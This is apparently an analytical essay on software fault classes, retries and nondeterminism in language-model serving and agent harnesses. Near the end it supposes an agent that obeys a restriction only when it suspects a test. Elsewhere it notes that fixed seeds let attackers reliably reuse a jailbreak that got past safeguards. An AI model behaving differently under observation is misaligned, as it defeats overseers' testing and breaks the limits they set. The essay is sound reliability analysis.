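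Restarts and retries take time, so the order in which operators try them matters. *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016) examines real Mandelbugs in eleven information technology systems in everyday use. It models how such systems recover and derives formulas for the average recovery time and the share of time a system is unavailable. Designers can use these formulas to compare recovery strategies.

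A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison involves. Suppose a retry takes 1 second and works 70% of the time. If it fails, restarting the application takes 60 seconds and works in 80% of the remaining cases. Rebooting the machine takes 600 seconds and always works. The average recovery time is

1 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 600 = 55 seconds

Always rebooting immediately takes 600 seconds, about eleven times as long. But if the fault is a Bohrbug and the user still wants the same request completed, the system spends 661 seconds on all three steps and then fails again.

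In *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024) argue that running the same program in a new or modified environment is often enough to deal with failures from Mandelbugs. This is an alternative to design diversity, the traditional approach, which is effective but expensive. A retry, a reboot and a switch to an identical replica all provide a new or modified environment. Trivedi and colleagues describe two systems that use these techniques, a cluster of IBM servers and Avaya's gateway servers.

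Results from Tandem's process pairs support this argument, at least for a mature operating system, because retries succeeded against 40 of 57 faults. The saving from using one program depends on how many of its failures come from Mandelbugs and how much the environment differs on the second attempt.

### Recorded schedules and the meaning of "complex"

The definition of a Mandelbug leaves some doubt about whether a fault must be complex in itself or need only seem complex to an engineer who hasn't yet found its cause.

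Weiss and colleagues partly settle this by allowing a Bohrbug's conditions to be "possibly not yet understood". A fault that causes a failure on every input longer than 4,096 characters is a Bohrbug even if nobody has noticed the pattern. But they also describe a Mandelbug's causes as so complex and obscure that the fault appears nondeterministic, and how obscure a cause is depends on the observer.

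An engineer's assumptions can add to a fault's apparent complexity, as they did when OpenAI investigated crashes in Rockset, a database system. The crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of hardware, so the engineers wrongly ruled out a hardware fault. They also assumed that every crash had the same cause, and spent days reconstructing a single crash without solving the problem. Several causes can look like one erratic fault until someone separates them, but separating them changes neither the failures nor the chance that a retry clears them.

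The Patriot fault raises a different difficulty because it is neither random nor obscure. GAO's table predicts the error to the nearest meter. The fault meets the definition of a Bohrbug if "running for more than about 20 hours" counts as a well-defined condition, but Grottke and Trivedi class it as a Mandelbug because they treat running time as part of the environment.

Races lead to the same problem. Suppose a developer records the order in which the two MySQL threads ran when the program failed, then forces them to run in that order again. The failure now occurs every time, so the fault seems to have become a Bohrbug, although nobody has changed the code.

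Some notation helps here. Let F(x, e) be 1 if input x causes a failure in environment e, and 0 if it doesn't. The thread schedule is part of e. With a Bohrbug, F depends only on x. With a Mandelbug, changing e can change the result for the same x. If e₁ is the environment of the first attempt and e₂ that of the second, then

r = P(F(x, e₂) = 1, given that F(x, e₁) = 1)

Replaying the schedule makes e₂ the same as e₁, so r is 1. In ordinary use the operating system chooses a new schedule, and r may be close to 0. A developer can therefore reproduce the failure by replaying the schedule, while a customer can usually avoid it by retrying. The fault is a Mandelbug when only the input is held fixed, but its failures are deterministic when the schedule is fixed too. Anyone who calls a failure deterministic therefore needs to state what stays fixed between attempts.

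The formula also applies to failures caused by a full disk. Most environments have free disk space, so the input usually succeeds. But if the retry comes a second later on the same machine, e₂ resembles e₁ and r is close to 1. A risk model must include how similar the two environments are, as well as how often the input fails across all environments.

Recording a schedule is often difficult. *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* calls record-and-replay tools impractical in many settings because they slow programs down and need tightly controlled conditions. Recording may also alter the timing and hide the race, the problem Lindsay named. Weiss and colleagues recommend tracing hardware built into the processor, which can send its data to an external device without disturbing the program. However, these devices typically hold only a few seconds of data, too little for a fault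 that takes hours to cause a failure.

In their 2024 article, Trivedi and colleagues define Mandelbugs without the word "complex", as faults whose activation or error propagation depends on the system environment. This test is clearer because it doesn't depend on what an engineer happens to know. It seems to exclude a fault that causes a failure after a long delay but doesn't depend on the environment. That exclusion is reasonable for a risk model, since repeating everything the program did would reproduce the failure. However, a retry from a clean state might still avoid the failure by leaving out the earlier step that activated the fault.

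### Triggers and the share of Mandelbugs

Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, argues that people confuse the two classes because the definitions don't use triggers. A trigger is the condition that activates a dormant fault, such as an unusual input, a heavy workload or a restart. Engineers who use orthogonal defect classification (ODC), an established method of categorizing bugs, already record a trigger for each bug. Chillarege sorted the triggers into those that indicate Bohrbugs and those that indicate Mandelbugs, then counted the bugs of each class in a commercial product. About 20% to 40% of the bugs were Mandelbugs.

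The result for spacecraft is similar. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified faults in the on-board software of 18 missions run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Weiss and colleagues report that, of 520 faults, 61.4% were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs, with 4.4% aging-related. The 4.4% must be a share of all 520 faults, which is 23 faults, because no whole number out of the 190 Mandelbugs comes to 4.4%. About 11 faults remained unclassified.

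Both estimates are much narrower than the 15% to 80% range that Grottke and Trivedi found in published data in 2007. The top of that range appears to come from Lee and Iyer's survival figure of 82%, which is not a count of Mandelbugs.

The shares set a rough limit on how much retries could help. If every fault caused failures equally often and a retry cleared every failure from a Mandelbug, r would be 319/509, or 0.63, for the classified spacecraft faults, and the retry factor would be 1.6. Chillarege's range gives factors from 1.25 to 1.67. These factors would be lower if conditions such as a full disk lasted through the retry, and higher if Mandelbugs caused more failures per fault than Bohrbugs.

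Chillarege also found that the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall as the product aged, and warned against generalizing from one case. Gray's argument about testing predicts that the share should rise, and the Michigan researchers had found no clear change in Apache or MySQL. Neither study supports applying Gray's argument to a product just because it is old.

Grottke and Trivedi soon used triggers themselves to analyze bugs in four large open-source systems, in *Fault triggers in open-source software* (Cotroneo, Grottke and colleagues, 2013).

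*PROBE* (2026) compares the triggers of bugs found by 14 configurations of AI coding agents with those of bugs that software maintainers had fixed. A specific input was enough to reveal 83.9% of the bugs the agents found, on average, compared with 74.3% of those the maintainers fixed. Only 4.7% of the bugs the agents found needed a specific environment, compared with 10.8% for the maintainers. For all 14 configurations, bugs that depend on timing, concurrency or load also made up a smaller share of the bugs found than of the bugs maintainers fixed. If developers rely on such agents for testing, they will probably remove Bohrbugs faster than Mandelbugs, which is the kind of filtering Gray assumed.

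The environment category in *PROBE* includes bugs that appear only on a particular platform or with a particular version of another program. These would count as Mandelbugs under the 2024 definition, but a retry on the same machine would fail again because the platform and version would be the same. A replica with a different version installed might succeed.

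## Ordinary nondeterminism in the software that runs a model

The learned part of a language model is a large set of numbers called weights. The rest of the system is ordinary software: the framework that does the arithmetic, the compiler that translates it for a particular chip, the server that groups users' requests, and the program that connects the model to tools. This code follows explicit rules, so it can contain Bohrbugs, Mandelbugs and aging-related bugs like any other program. Some of it also makes output vary from run to run, which is easy to mistake for the effect of deliberate sampling. One way to separate the two is to turn sampling off and see what still varies.

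### Why output varies at temperature 0

On most commercial services, the same prompt can give different text even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to the order in which computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's scores come from very long sums, so the last digits still depend on the order of addition.

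The calculations that produce a token rarely add numbers in an order that depends on when each of a chip's cores finishes. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was identical every time. This is evidence against a common explanation of nondeterminism, which is that cores finish at unpredictable times and add their results in whatever order they finish.

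The order in which a server adds up one user's numbers depends on how many other people are using the server, because it processes several requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can take one request and add up its numbers from start to finish. If the batch is small, the software splits one request's sum among several cores to avoid leaving cores idle, then combines the parts. In the notation of the previous section, batch size is part of the environment e. The same set of requests always produces the same outputs, but each user controls only one request in the set.

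These rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied, especially at temperature 0. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, and a different order of addition swaps the two figures. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so the swap always changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter". With sampling at temperature 1, it changes each word's probability by only 0.001.

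Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two random completions matched less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

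Both answers are true, so the experiment measured variation rather than failure. A retry would almost certainly have corrected "New York City" if it had been wrong, but would almost always have repeated "Queens" if that had been wrong. A retry a second later may also run under much the same load as the first attempt, which would make r higher than these counts suggest.

To remove the variation, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. One of them is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. The standard software splits attention's long sums into a number of pieces that depends on the batch, while the new version uses pieces of a fixed size. With these changes, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software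 and 42 seconds with the fastest deterministic version.

At temperature 0, these changes have the same effect on failures as replaying a recorded thread schedule, because every retry repeats the first attempt.

### Identical bits, stable distributions and stable meaning

Joshi and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper partly as a reply to Thinking Machines Lab. They argue that identical output is the wrong default goal for a language model, and they distinguish three levels of reproducibility.

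The strictest form of reproducibility is bitwise determinism, in which every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility requires only that each possible output keeps the same probability, so individual answers may differ but success rates stay the same. Semantic stability requires the meaning or the task outcome to stay the same, even if the wording changes. The two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, mean the same thing although their wording differs.

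Distributional reproducibility is the most important of these for a risk model. The per-input failure probability θ(x) describes future runs only if the distribution does not change. If a provider changes the weights without notice or introduces a serving bug, earlier measurements of θ(x) and r may no longer apply. Semantic stability determines whether variation affects failures. If ten runs give ten wordings of the same wrong answer, r is still 1.

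Variation at temperature 0 can affect accuracy as well as wording. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same set of tasks changed by double-digit percentages between runs. They also report that final answers are often much more stable than the text around them, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

Their case against bitwise determinism is weaker than it looks, because their definition rules out sampling. They argue that a single fixed answer hides rare but dangerous outputs and removes the alternative lines of reasoning that voting methods need. Those are good reasons to sample, but an operator can do so with reproducible arithmetic by changing only the seed between attempts.

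The inference engines vLLM and SGLang, which run models for many services, now have deterministic modes, but Joshi and colleagues note that these are still noticeably slower. Users can't assume that a provider has turned one on. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how reliably models operate particle physics software, notes that the provider of one tested model was not deterministic at temperature 0.

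### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's explanation, which blamed three overlapping bugs in the software around the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
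- A wrong setting on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
- A bug in XLA:TPU, the compiler for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

A retry would have worked differently against each. If every misrouted request failed and each retry went to a server chosen afresh, r in the worst hour would have been about 0.16 and the retry factor about 6. But according to a third-party summary of Anthropic's report, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. That pushes r toward 1 within a conversation. The wrong setting affected only TPU servers, so a retry on either of the other two kinds of chip Anthropic uses would have avoided it.

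The compiler bug involved approximate top-k, an operation that quickly picks the highest-scoring tokens before the software samples one. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, which makes this a Mandelbug that a retry might clear. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, the bug also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, which makes it a Heisenbug in Lindsay's sense too. A workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround on August 26. Anthropic then switched to an exact version of the operation, which is slightly less efficient.

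Google's engineers have run into similar bugs in the same compiler. To save time, XLA:TPU merges several operations into one routine, called a fused kernel, and keeps the intermediate values inside the chip. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) explain in *XLA from the Trenches* that engineers usually split the kernel to see those values, but splitting it changes its timing and memory use and often makes the bug disappear.

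In one case, a program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to measure the rounding error. The compiler skipped the rounding inside the fused kernel, so all 131,072 differences came out as zero. Splitting the kernel forced the program to write the numbers to memory in 16 bits, which restored the rounding. Cano and colleagues call bugs that vanish in this way Heisenbugs, which fits Lindsay's usage. By Gray's test, however, this one is a Bohrbug, because the unsplit kernel gives zero on every run. Cano and colleagues eventually found it by pausing the chip at the start of the kernel and reading its internal values one step at a time, without changing the code.

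Testing by Cano and colleagues has led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, most of which silently produced wrong numbers. One bug caused a program that wrote to position 5 of a 300-item list to overwrite position 261 as well, because the compiler numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which repeat every 256. A retry would overwrite both positions again. They also describe races and reads of uninitialized memory but did not concentrate on these, so their fixes can't show how common each class is.

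Anthropic had another case in spring 2026, in its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program repeat the deletion on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. This is a Mandelbug triggered by timing. Retrying in the same session would not have fixed it, but a new session would have started without the problem.

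Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Two other changes were also lowering quality for different users at different times, so the complaints looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The 2025 bugs had overlapped in the same way, and in both years Anthropic's own evaluations initially missed the problem. According to a passage from the company's report quoted in Willison (2025), one reason the evaluations missed the 2025 bugs was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

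### Bugs in frameworks and inference engines

Du, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, applied Grottke and Trivedi's classes to 3,555 bug reports from TensorFlow, MXNet and PaddlePaddle, three frameworks for building and running neural networks. Only 41.7% to 50.6% of each framework's reports described actual bugs, about 1,550 in total. More than two thirds of these bugs in each framework were Bohrbugs. Under the assumptions used for the spacecraft faults, r would be above 0.67 and the retry factor below 1.5. The Bohrbugs' share tended to grow over time in MXNet and PaddlePaddle, as it seemed to in Chillarege's product, which again conflicts with Gray's argument about testing.

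Some bugs not classed as Bohrbugs would also recur on a retry. One MXNet function calculated the length of a vector in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. If the squares of the vector's entries added up to more than that, the function returned an invalid result. Du and colleagues class this bug as aging-related because numerical errors accumulate. But the overflow happens within a single call and depends only on the vector, so the same vector triggers it on the first call and on every retry, which fits the definition of a Bohrbug better.

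*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examines 929 bugs in newer software. Of these, 664 appeared while an engine was running a model, and 59% of those stopped the engine. An operator can easily detect such a stop and restart the engine. The other 271 or so didn't stop the engine, so a monitor that checks only whether it is running would miss them. The study sorts bugs by symptom and root cause, so it doesn't show how many a retry would clear.

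### Service errors that outlast six attempts

Programs that call a model over a network usually retry when the service returns an error, on the assumption that the problem will pass. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested how well 18 models give advice in 230 situations, which took 4,140 calls. Their program tried each call up to six times, waiting between attempts. Six calls failed on every attempt. Two calls to GPT-4o failed because the account had run out of quota, and four to Mistral 7B failed because the machine making the calls lacked the necessary client program.

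Neither condition goes away by itself in the time a program normally waits, so both belong with the full disks in the Michigan study. Someone had to buy more quota or install the client, or the program had to send the work to another account or machine.

The error code alone may not show which kind of failure has occurred. The GPT-4o calls returned code 429, which services also use when a client sends requests too quickly, and waiting does solve that problem. In *HEPToolBench 1.2*, four calls to another model returned code 400, which normally means that the request itself is faulty, but the calls worked when the testers repeated them with the same prompts and settings.

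*VideoGen-Agent* (2026) allowed fewer attempts, three per operation, and left none of its 600 video prompts unresolved. This is consistent with the six persistent failures. At Ariel and Laban's rate, 600 tasks would produce 0.9 such failures on average, and none about 40% of the time if the failures were independent.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* excludes quota errors, server errors and timeouts from its scores and repeats the affected calls, but it counts a malformed answer from a completed call as the model's failure. This is sensible for comparing models. Users of the service experience both kinds of failure, however, so a risk model built on such scores has to add the service errors back in.

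### Code that fails only on some outputs

In agents, the model is harder to separate from the code around it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects 255 bugs from four agent tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each failure depends on both what the model did and how the harness, the code that connects the model to its tools, handled it.

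Suppose a harness can't handle file names that contain spaces, and the model produces such a name in one run out of ten. If the same model output, with a space in the file name, is replayed, the harness fails every time and the fault is a Bohrbug. If the user's request is repeated and the model generates a new output each time, the failure appears in a tenth of runs, so a retry with a new random draw usually avoids it. Developers could correct the harness or train the model to avoid spaces, but only correcting the harness removes the fault from the code.

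## Whether failures caused by sampling are Heisenbugs

Suppose a language model answers a question wrongly, and the user asks again and gets the right answer. If the software around the model worked properly both times, only the random numbers differed. This resembles what Gray found in Tandem's error logs, and it suggests an argument for relying on retries:

1. A prompt that failed often succeeds when someone runs it again.
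2. Failures that vanish on a retry are Heisenbugs.
3. Heisenbugs earn retry credit, meaning that a risk model may assume a lower failure probability because the system tries again.

The argument that retries can be expected to work on failures caused by sampling uses "Heisenbug" in two senses. In the second premise, the word describes what happened to one failure, while in the third it describes a class of faults in mature software, for which Gray had measured how often retries worked.

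### How often a failed prompt succeeds

The claim that a failed prompt "often" succeeds needs a number. Joshi and colleagues describe a language model as something that assigns a probability to every possible output, and not as a function that returns a single output. Fix the model, the input x and the settings, and give each run new random numbers. The per-input failure probability is then

θ(x) = Σ P(y given x) × fail(x, y)

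The sum covers every possible output y, and fail(x, y) is 1 if y is wrong for the input x and 0 if it is right, so θ(x) is the total probability the model gives to wrong outputs.

If a program's only faults are Bohrbugs, θ(x) is either 0 or 1 on every input. A failure caused by sampling occurs on an input where θ(x) is between 0 and 1. For a fixed x, a second attempt with new random numbers is independent of the first, so the repeat-failure probability r for that input is θ(x).

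One failure followed by one success reveals little about θ(x). If every value seems equally likely beforehand, the two results leave a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.91. The user who got the right answer on the second try cannot tell from these two tries whether the component usually answers x correctly.

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson designed a test that can separate these cases, described in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. They wrote 60 templates for programming questions. One asks for a function that sums the even numbers between two positions in a list, and changing the positions produces a "neighbourhood" of very similar questions. They gave the questions to 22 models, at each model's default temperature and at 0, and collected 1.32 million answers. That is 500 answers per template for each model and temperature, or five per question if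 each template produced 100 questions.

Honarvar and colleagues score each model in three ways. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Correctness potential is the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and consistent correctness is the share of questions whose answers are all correct.

You can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model's failures will recur on a retry. Suppose model A fails half the time on every question, while model B always fails on half of the questions and never fails on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a retry clears half of model A's failures and none of model B's. Over five runs, model A gives at least one correct answer on 97% of questions and five correct answers on 3%, while model B scores 50% on both measures.

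The real models solved some neighbourhoods completely, failed others completely, and partly solved many others. Partial success doesn't prove that chance was involved, because a model might always solve the question for positions 1 to 8 and always fail it for positions 100 to 200. A gap between correctness potential and consistent correctness is better evidence of chance, since it appears only if the same question gets both right and wrong answers. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones would fail on different questions, but the method would still work.

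### Gray's retry test

Gray called a fault a Bohrbug if the second attempt also failed. This gave clear results at Tandem because the second attempt nearly always worked. With a language model, the label becomes random. If θ(x) is 0.5, half of the failures on x count as Heisenbugs and half as Bohrbugs, although the model, prompt and settings are the same.

The label also depends on how many times an engineer retries. In the earlier example, where a wrong token scores higher than the right one and θ(x) is 0.88, one retry fails 88% of the time, five retries all fail 53% of the time, and 20 all fail 8% of the time. An engineer will probably record a Bohrbug if they stop after one retry, but a Heisenbug if they allow up to 20.

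Race conditions have the same problem in principle, but if one causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts, a single retry almost always gives the same result as a hundred retries would.

### The seed as input, state or environment

The Michigan researchers' test avoids random labels because it classifies a failure only by whether the failure depends on something outside the program that is likely to change before a retry. Applying the test to a language model requires deciding whether the seed is part of the program or outside it.

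Let u stand for the random numbers used in one run, and let F(x, u) be 1 if that run fails and 0 if it succeeds. With everything else fixed, F is completely deterministic, and θ(x) is the share of possible values of u for which F(x, u) is 1. The classification depends on what happens to u between attempts:

| Where the seed belongs | What happens to it on a retry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the user sends it with the prompt | The user's request stays the same, so the seed does too | Bohrbug |
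| State: the program keeps it in memory | It returns if recovery restores the memory, and may change if the program starts afresh | Either |
| Environment: the operating system supplies it | A new seed replaces it | Heisenbug, if θ(x) is well below 1 |

The Michigan researchers and Gray would differ on the second row. The Michigan researchers' kind of recovery would also restore the random number generator's position, so the second attempt would draw the same numbers and fail again. After Gray's kind of reset, a program that picks a new seed at startup would draw different numbers.

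The Michigan study also has a precedent for the third row. One of Apache's seven transient bugs appeared when the operating system had not gathered enough unpredictable events to produce random numbers. The researchers expected more events to arrive during recovery. They treated the supply of randomness as part of the environment, at least in that case.

Joshi and colleagues ask more broadly whether "same input" should include the type of hardware, the software version and the other requests in a batch. They take the user's point of view and count only the prompt as input. A seed that the user neither chooses nor sees is then part of the environment. This is the natural reading for commercial services that pick the seed themselves, and it makes a sampled failure transient under the Michigan test.

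Moving the seed from one row to another changes the fault's name but not the model or θ(x). To predict the result of a retry, an engineer needs to know whether it will use new random numbers and, if so, how large θ(x) is.

### Complexity and observation

Grottke and Trivedi's test is whether a fault's activation or error propagation is complex. When a token is sampled, activation is unpredictable but simple, because a wrong token is chosen whenever a random number falls in the interval assigned to it. However, Trivedi and colleagues' later definition requires only that the failure depend on the system environment, which it does if the operating system supplies the random seed.

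Errors can propagate in complex ways, especially in agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step, and nobody notices the mistake until the agent is stuck in an endless loop. Agents that repair software often take more than 40 steps, so the visible failure can come long after the mistake that caused it. Such a delay is one of Grottke and Trivedi's two marks of a Mandelbug. But the delay would be just as long with a fixed seed, so it comes from the length of the task, not from sampling.

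Chillarege criticized these definitions for leaving out triggers, and the omission matters even more for a language model. Every request uses the same weights, so any defect in them is always present. The prompt, the settings and the random numbers together determine whether the defect causes a failure.

Heisenbugs in Lindsay's sense change when someone tries to observe them. Saving the output doesn't change a sampling failure, because the software has already drawn the tokens. But an engineer trying to reproduce the failure may set the temperature to 0, which can make it disappear. In the earlier example with θ(x) at 0.12, the right token has the higher score, so the failure never occurs at temperature 0. The engineer may conclude that nothing is wrong while about one user in eight still gets a wrong answer.

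Asking the model to explain each step can also hide a failure, because it changes the input. Recording the seed and settings is safer than changing them, but Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks give limited support for controlling, replaying or even logging the random parts of a run.

### The case for an "engineered Heisenbug"

Sampling could be described as a deliberate Heisenbug, since developers add the randomness and operators can switch it off. The randomness gives a language model one advantage over the programs Gray studied, where a retry could succeed only if conditions happened to have changed. Each retry of the model makes a new random draw by design, and the earlier result does not affect it.

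The Michigan researchers described earlier recovery systems that used a similar idea, delivering messages in a different order on the second attempt to try to avoid a race. They pointed out that this helps only with bugs that already depend on the environment. Reordering messages would not have stopped MySQL from crashing when it counted the rows of an empty table. Similarly, drawing another random sample does not help on an input where θ(x) is 1.

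Operators' ability to switch sampling off is not strong evidence that randomness is the defect. If it were, switching sampling off would remove the failures, but in the two-token example this happens only when the right token scores higher. The defect lies in the probabilities the model learned, and the random draw only determines which runs reveal it.

For this reason, treating a "sampling artifact" as an alternative to a genuine defect is misleading. Huo and colleagues do this when they list the possible explanations for a failed test. They compare such tests to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on another without any change to the program. If θ(x) is 0.12, a test that runs once will pass 88% of the time, and that pass is as much a result of sampling as a failure would have been.

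The comparison with Heisenbugs has a larger weakness, because Gray's argument that testing removes most Bohrbugs does not carry over well to a language model. A programmer who learns that MySQL crashes on empty tables can fix the crash for every empty table by adding the missing check, but a developer who finds a question that a model always gets wrong has no such line to correct. Retraining may fix that answer, but it also changes many others. The models that Honarvar and colleagues tested failed some neighbourhoods completely, which shows that persistent failures survive in released models.

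Some training methods may filter failures in the opposite direction. Suppose a method lets the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the successful attempts. It will have successes to reinforce on a task where θ(x) is 0.5, but none where θ(x) is 1. The model then improves on tasks where a retry could already have succeeded, while its persistent failures remain. Developers can counteract this by adding worked solutions or easier versions of the same task, but they have to know which tasks need them.

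"Engineered Heisenbug" therefore accurately describes what happens on a retry, but not the fault itself. Whether the label applies depends on the combination of model, input and settings, so it can't be settled for a model's faults in general. The same weights may give a θ(x) of 0 on one question, 0.12 on another and 1 on a third, and changing the temperature can shift the 0.12.

Ordinary bugs also depend on their surroundings. For example, a race between two threads causes no failure on a system that never runs them at the same time. But a programmer can usually find the code responsible for the race, and correcting it removes the failure for every input. A language model rarely contains a fault that specific to label or repair.

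### Whether Heisenbugs earn retry credit

If a Heisenbug is any fault whose failure disappeared on a retry, then retries work on Heisenbugs by definition. Gray sometimes used the word this way, as when he counted recoverable software faults in MVS as Heisenbugs. But a fault can then be called a Heisenbug only after a retry has succeeded, and a risk model has to predict whether the retry will succeed.

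If "Heisenbug" instead means a fault with a certain kind of cause, such as timing or random numbers, an engineer can apply the label beforehand. But the label then doesn't justify retry credit, because the cause doesn't determine how often the failure recurs. Grottke and colleagues write only that the elusive nature of Mandelbugs "provides opportunities" for recovery.

Gray was confident in retries because he had counted how often they worked in particular programs, such as Tandem's spooler. Another program needs its own count, whatever its faults are called.

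The argument works better without the word "Heisenbug". Suppose the system detects a failure on input x, goes back to exactly the same input, and draws new random numbers. The probability that both attempts fail is

θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

The retry factor for that input is therefore 1/θ(x). Retrying does help with sampled failures, but the benefit ranges from almost nothing to a very large factor, and knowing that sampling was involved is not enough to determine its size.

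### Replayed seeds, temperature 0 and reworded prompts

Fixing the seed makes it one of the settings, and θ(x) for the new combination is either 0 or 1. A failure is then a Bohrbug until someone changes the seed.

An exact replay also requires the same serving system. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results for repeated seeds and supplied a "fingerprint" that helped users notice when the system behind the model had changed. If the fingerprint differs on the second attempt, the failure may disappear for reasons unrelated to sampling.

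Fixing the seed also affects security. Suppose a malicious prompt gets past a model's safeguards in one run out of 20. If the operator fixes the seed, the prompt works either every time or never. An attacker who tries many such prompts will find that about one in 20 works, and can then reuse the successful ones with certainty. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that once someone finds an exploit in a deterministic system, it can be reproduced reliably.

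Temperature 0 would also make θ(x) either 0 or 1 if computers did exact arithmetic. In practice, the serving software introduces rounding differences between batches, which leave some variation. Honarvar and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 improved consistent correctness by different amounts for different models, but made no meaningful difference to accuracy for most of them.

If the total number of failures stays the same while more questions succeed every time, the failures must be concentrated on fewer questions. Those questions fail more often, so a retry at the same temperature is less likely to succeed. An operator who lowers the temperature to make a system more dependable may therefore make its retries less useful.

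Rewording a prompt changes x to x′, so the second attempt has a different failure probability, θ(x′). Joshi and colleagues report that models that seem perfectly reliable on a standard prompt can fail at a substantial rate when the wording or the order of its parts changes. It follows that rewording can also avoid a failure, when someone starts with a wording that fails and switches to one that works.

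Whether running a model again with a reworded prompt counts as a retry depends on what "the same operation" means. The Michigan researchers held the user's requests fixed, which makes sense for someone who wants a particular web page. But someone who asks a model for the capital of Australia cares about the answer, not the wording of the question. If only the task has to stay the same, the wording is part of the environment, and a failure that recurs on every run of one prompt can still be transient because another wording may avoid it.

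This works only if the new wording is equivalent to the original. The questions in each of Honarvar and colleagues' neighbourhoods are similar but not equivalent, so a correct answer to one cannot replace a correct answer to another.

### Agent-reactive bugs

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* identifies 255 bugs that appear only when the model produces a particular output, which is 8.4% of the 3,037 reports with enough discussion to analyze.

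In one case from Gemini CLI, the model wrote a valid code-change description that contained backticks. The harness passed the description to the command line, which treats anything between backticks as a command, so that part of the description disappeared. In another case, from the agent framework CrewAI, the model wrote a question for a coworker agent but left out the coworker's name. The harness filled the gap with an empty value, and the tool failed when it tried to read the value as text.

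Let q(x) be the probability that the model produces an output that activates the harness fault, and let h be the probability that the harness then fails. If these are the only failures, then

θ(x) = q(x) × h

For both of these bugs, h is 1 or close to it. As with the file names that contain spaces, the harness has a Bohrbug that looks like a Heisenbug to users. Fixing the harness makes h zero for every model and prompt. Training the model only lowers q(x), and a different model may use more backticks.

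Users and developers often disagree about whether to change the harness or the model. Users submitted a harness repair or blamed the harness in 168 of the 255 cases. Developers accepted a harness repair in 62 cases and said that the model was responsible in 39. In the other 154, they either joined the discussion without deciding where to make the fix or did not respond.

A low q(x) also makes repairs hard to test. If the model produces the harmful output once in 100 runs, a developer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The study recommends saving the output or imitating it in a test, which works like replaying a recorded thread schedule.

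A retry with new random numbers can still fail if the first failure has changed the input. In 33 of the 255 cases, the agent repeated the same unsuccessful action. One Gemini CLI user asked for a change to a file, and the model tried to replace a passage that didn't exactly match anything in it. The tool reported no match. The model read the file again, made the same mistake, and kept doing so until it reached a limit or the user stopped it. Each attempt used a new draw, but the model's input now included its earlier attempts. θ(x) for the original request is little help in estimating θ for that longer input.

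In another case, a long Gemini CLI session stopped with an error about a mismatch between the number of tool results and the number of tool calls. Every later prompt produced the same error, and the user found no way to continue. A failure that depended on one model output had become permanent for that session, with r equal to 1, though a new session would probably have avoided it.

### Behavior that depends on a suspected test

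A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested, and Lindsay's sense of Heisenbug fits the resulting failures much better than it fits those caused by sampling. For example, an agent might always respect a restriction when it suspects a test and always ignore it otherwise, so that its failure probability θ is 0 in testing and 1 in real use. Observation changes this failure, as Lindsay's definition requires, but the failure is a Bohrbug by Gray's test because every retry in real use fails.

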